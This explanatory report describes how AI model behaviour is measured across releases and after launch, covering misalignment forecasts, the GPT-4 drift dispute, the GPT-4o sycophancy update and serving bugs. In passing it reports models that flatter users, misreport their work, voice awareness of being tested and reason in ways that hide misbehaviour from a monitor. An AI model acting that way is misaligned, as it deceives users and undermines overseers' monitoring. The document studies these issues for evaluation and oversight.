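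Astra's awareness of being tested complicates the result. The rate of such awareness was only 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models, so this simulation was less convincing than the one for ChatGPT. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so the suspicions it voiced don't explain the improvement.

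Suspicions that Astra didn't voice might have affected the results. The monitoring model judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, so some of the fall in flags could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This is more of a concern for milder flags, such as those for overconfident reports, because severe actions such as deleting data are easier to see without the reasoning.

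OpenAI warns that these simulations mainly reflect use by its own staff. Its engineers often run models at the highest reasoning effort, so a customer running short tasks at low effort might see a smaller difference between the releases.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to the ChatGPT models of the time to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with real use.

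The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. This accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a 10% or 30% change between successive releases.

Forecasting errors are probably larger for honesty. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. They report errors about 37 times as large for six behaviours closely tied to tool use, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and misreported work, as for the rest. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across eight behaviours that include all six, so the finding that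 these errors are larger is more trustworthy than the size of the difference. The gap makes sense because WildChat's conversations are old and short. Two-thirds of those sampled have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A confident answer alone gives the grader little evidence of any doubts in the reasoning.

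Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Petri instead generates artificial conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, so its scores, like those on hard prompts, aren't forecasts of how often users will meet a problem.

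The agreement could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as hallucination and poorly judged refusals. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so this check doesn't rule out that bias.

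Sheahan and Carroll had no real-world rates to compare with their results for other developers' models, because companies can't share private conversations with one another. WildChat might also suit OpenAI's models best, since it consists of ChatGPT conversations. For OpenAI's own releases, the real rates used to judge the forecasts come only from OpenAI. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts and redo the arithmetic, but they can't draw a new sample of conversations or check the grader's verdicts on them.

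## Detecting changes after release

A model can become more or less reliable after launch while keeping the same name. The provider may point an alias at a different snapshot, retrain the model behind its app, or introduce a fault in its servers. The best-known attempt to measure such changes was in 2023. The models it tested are now obsolete, but the dispute over its results still matters to anyone who sees a score suddenly fall.

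### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled numbers correctly as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counted the "happy numbers" in a range correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answered opinion-poll questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
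| Wrote code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answered questions that require searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) GPT-3.5 improved on some of the tasks where GPT-4 got worse. Its accuracy on prime numbers, for example, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

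Chance can't explain changes this large. GPT-3.5's March and June snapshots gave different answers to 27% of the opinion questions. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, in an early version of the null test, the answers differed between runs on only 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one.

Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, so they tested this separately with simple requests. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March snapshot complied 99.5% of the time and the June snapshot 0.5%. The June snapshot used the brackets but capitalised the word inside them. A person would hardly notice, but a program looking for "[yes]" would have failed almost every time. GPT-4's scores for removing quotation marks and for adding a comma to each word hardly changed between the snapshots, but its score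 for doing both at once fell by 24 points.

The June snapshot followed instructions less reliably than the March snapshot on some tasks, but not on all of them. In March, GPT-4 scored only 1.2% on the Wikipedia questions, partly because it didn't use the format that the search software required. In one case it found the right answer, but the software couldn't read it.

### The dispute over prime numbers

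The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called a complete reversal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could score 100% on this test by always answering "prime". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite". On their account, GPT-4's usual answer had changed, but it hadn't lost any mathematical ability.

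Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gains its capabilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Later training is much cheaper, happens regularly, and can change how a model responds to a prompt without changing what it can do.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. They drew these from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 67% of which are easy to identify as composite because they are even or end in 5. A model that labelled those composite and every other number prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had avoided this shortcut by excluding composites with any factor below 30. The revised scores seem to restore the decline, but because of the shortcut they are still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's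 explanation.

They agree with Chen and colleagues that the June snapshot had stopped reasoning in writing. The average reply to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, although the prompt asked the model to think step by step. That request raised accuracy by 24.4 points in March and by 0.1 in June.

The programming result still holds, but only for code run exactly as delivered. The June snapshot had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which kept the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of programs that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems, that gain could be chance, but there is no sign of a decline in ability. A customer whose software ran the replies directly would still have seen most of them fail.

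### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review before release.

The new version generally did well on the standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

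The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes it helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The test also used those ratings as a measure of success. If users tend to approve of flattery, the same bias would have affected the training and the test.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a fault that lasted a few days could reach many of them.

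OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the August 2026 update

OpenAI published a full system card when it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI reports that Sol's factual error rates fell by roughly 60%, and that Luna's fell by over 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts but by about 30% on the other two sets.

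The card has no section on honesty, deception or sycophancy. OpenAI may have tested for these without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell from the card whether the update made ChatGPT more or less honest.

OpenAI's card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), does disclose a regression. OpenAI tested the models in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out harmful replies about self-harm. The PDF edition gives scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. The scores convert to these failure rates.

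| Version | Share of replies that broke the self-harm policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 8.9% |

Sol failed three times as often as the version it replaced but less often than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, so a comparison with the original would have shown an improvement. The June update alone reduced the failure rate by more than three-quarters, but the model's name did not change.

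OpenAI released Sol anyway, because a trial with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more weight to a good result from users than to a warning from another source. But this trial measured the specific harm and not just general approval, and OpenAI published the conflicting results and promised to investigate them.

### Faults in the servers

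A model can also get worse without being retrained. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025.

On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in the most affected hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server.

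The second bug was a faulty setting, introduced on August 25, that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, or obvious errors into code. The third affected how the system picked each word. Anthropic had been working around a known fault since December 2024 and removed the workaround in late August, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault that sometimes discarded the most probable word. The deeper fault appeared or not depending on conditions such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

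Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the tests were too noisy. With 0.8% of requests affected, about eight questions in a 1,000-question test would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers had been wrong as a result, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points, less than a test of that size can reliably detect.

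Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The symptoms differed between platforms, and Anthropic didn't immediately connect a surge in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters. A model that is working properly almost never puts Thai into an English answer, so even one or two cases are a clear warning, unlike one or two extra wrong answers.

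Like the 2025 faults, the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026 came from the serving software.

### A reversal under one alias

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measures how chatbots respond to users who are drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. The language model Kimi K2 plays the user for 20 turns. Graders score each of the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

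The researchers tested the alias `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the project behind the test. On the same 14 opening prompts, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but helpful behaviour was more common in October. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations. Human graders also scored the October set and found 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour.

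Different teams ran the two tests, so differences in their set-ups could have caused part of the change. But both teams also tested GPT-4o through its own alias and got about the same results, which makes this explanation less likely. OpenAI's documentation describes the GPT-5 alias as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT is using, so customers should expect the model behind it to change. Kirgis and colleagues don't trace the reversal to a particular update. The reversal was an improvement, but it meant that the August results no longer described the model people were using in October.

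An alias may also behave differently from the app it is supposed to match. When the researchers pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand, GPT-4o showed 7.4 units of harmful behaviour per turn, weighted by severity, compared with 12.7 through the API. GPT-5 showed 2.3 in the app and 2.0 through the API. Harmful behaviour therefore fell by a factor of 3.3 between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the app, but a tester using only the API would have reported a factor of 6.5.

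### How outsiders can detect a change

Outsiders can ask a model the same questions regularly. *ChatLog* (2023), by Tu and colleagues, sent 1,000 fixed questions to ChatGPT three times a day. At $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, this cost about $3 a day if a question and its answer averaged 500 tokens. According to Chen and colleagues, the project found mostly small changes (less than 5%) on common tests.

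Neither study stated the smallest change it could have detected and, as Kaplan points out, neither did Kirgis and colleagues. That minimum depends on how much an unchanged model's results vary between runs. Suppose a customer runs the same model twice on 200 questions, and 10% of them are answered correctly in one run but not the other. The difference in accuracy between the two runs then has a standard error of √(0.10 ÷ 200), or 2.2 percentage points, so comparing one day with another reliably detects only changes of about 6.3 points or more. Comparing one week's average of daily runs with another's lowers this to about 2.4 points.

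The customer only needs to know whether the model has changed on these particular questions, not how two releases compare in general, so every further run adds precision. But the questions can't reveal a change in anything they don't cover. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update had this weakness.

A tester can also look for changes in the wording of replies without judging whether the replies are correct. If the tester asks the model to name a European city 200 times in one week and 200 times in the next, and the share of "Paris" replies falls from 60% to 45%, *z* is 3.0 and the change is unlikely to be due to chance. This test needs only 400 one-word replies. For longer text, the tester can use a program to measure how similar any two replies are, then check whether replies from the same week resemble each other more than replies from different weeks. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this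 kind of problem "model equality testing" in a 2025 paper on identifying which model an API is serving.

Token probabilities can reveal the same change with far fewer requests. Only some APIs report how likely the model was to choose each word, but with those, a single reply could show that "Paris" had a 60% chance. Estimating that figure to within about one point by counting replies would take 2,400 requests. Token probabilities are harder to use with a model that reasons before answering, because its reasoning varies between requests and changes the probabilities of the words that follow.

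Both methods can give false alarms. A harmless change of hardware can shift the probabilities slightly, so the tester must first record how much they vary in normal service. The methods also do not show whether a change is an improvement. Both take little effort, so they are most useful for deciding when to run the full set of questions and grade the answers.

Reply length is even easier to track, because customers already have the data. A customer tracking it would have noticed GPT-4's drop from 638 characters to 4 without grading any answers.

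### What a fixed snapshot protects against

Customers can avoid surprise updates by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias, but the provider can still introduce faults in its servers. In August 2025, Sonnet 4's replies got worse even though its weights didn't change.

Snapshots also don't last. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept them for only a few months, which made it hard to reproduce research or build dependable products. Researchers still had this problem in 2025. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google replaced the model twice during the study. The May version tried to persuade on extreme topics very often, contrary to Google's policy, and the June version tried much less often. After Google withdrew the earlier versions, nobody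 outside the company could repeat the comparison.

A snapshot gives the customer time to choose when to switch. The customer should test the replacement while the old snapshot is still available, and save the old snapshot's answers for later comparisons.

### When to believe complaints

In the months before Chen and colleagues published their study, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. A widely shared claim that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money may have added to this effect by giving people a reason to blame ordinary mistakes on the company. OpenAI denied the claim, and the study contained no evidence for it.

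But users can correctly notice a change and misidentify it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people use long trial and error to find prompts that suit a model, and an update can stop those prompts from working. The user then gets worse results even though the model is as capable as before. Willison's main complaint was that OpenAI published too little about its changes for anyone to tell these cases apart.

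In early August 2025, Claude's users began reporting a fault that Anthropic's tests had missed. The first reports did not stand out from the usual level of complaints, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Users gave contradictory but accurate accounts, because only some of them were getting degraded replies.

A general complaint that a model feels worse is weak evidence, because people say this about unchanged models too. A complaint is much more useful if it includes the prompt, the reply and the time, so someone can repeat the request. Several similar complaints that begin on the same day are even stronger evidence, especially if the provider changed something that day.

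### A monitoring routine for a customer

Consider a firm that uses a model to read 5,000 invoices a day. Its routine could look like this.

1. Request a dated snapshot, and record the model ID, effort level and prompt with every reply. Keep the previous snapshot or another tested model ready for use.
2. Collect 200 past invoices with known answers. Include some that should make the model admit a problem, such as a missing page or an attachment that won't open.
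3. Run the set daily for two weeks before relying on it, to learn how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
4. Check every live reply automatically for unreadable formatting, unexpected characters, refusals and unusual length.
5. Run the 200 invoices every day, at different hours and in separate sessions, through the same cloud service that handles the real ones. A fault may affect only one service or one group of servers.
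6. Each week, compare the average score with the baseline and have a person read 50 live replies. The person may notice a fault that nobody thought to test for.
7. Run a full comparison before changing the snapshot, prompt or effort level, and whenever the provider announces an update.

The firm should set its limits in advance. If it tested for a change every day at the usual 5% threshold, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. The limits below assume that its scores vary as much as those in the earlier example with 200 questions, and that five live replies a day are normally unreadable.

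| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies | 15 in a day | Switch at once |
| Daily score | More than 5 points below the baseline | Repeat the same day, and switch if the result holds |
| Weekly average | More than 2 points below the baseline | Have people check the new errors, and switch if they are real |
| False claim to have read or checked an invoice | One case that happens again when repeated | Switch, and check recent invoices by hand |

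The daily score would cross its limit by chance less than once in 1,000 runs, and the weekly average would do so about once in six years. The last limit does not need a statistical basis because a false claim of this kind could hide many other errors.

Before switching, the firm should make sure that it hasn't changed its own prompt or software. The best alternative depends on the cause of the fault. Returning to the previous snapshot should fix a problem with a new one, but it may not fix a problem with the servers, because both snapshots may run on the same ones. In that case, another cloud service may be a better choice. For example, the bug that put Thai characters into Claude's replies affected Anthropic's own API but not the other companies' platforms that offered the same models. A firm that uses an alias can return to the previous snapshot only if the provider still offers it under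 its own name.
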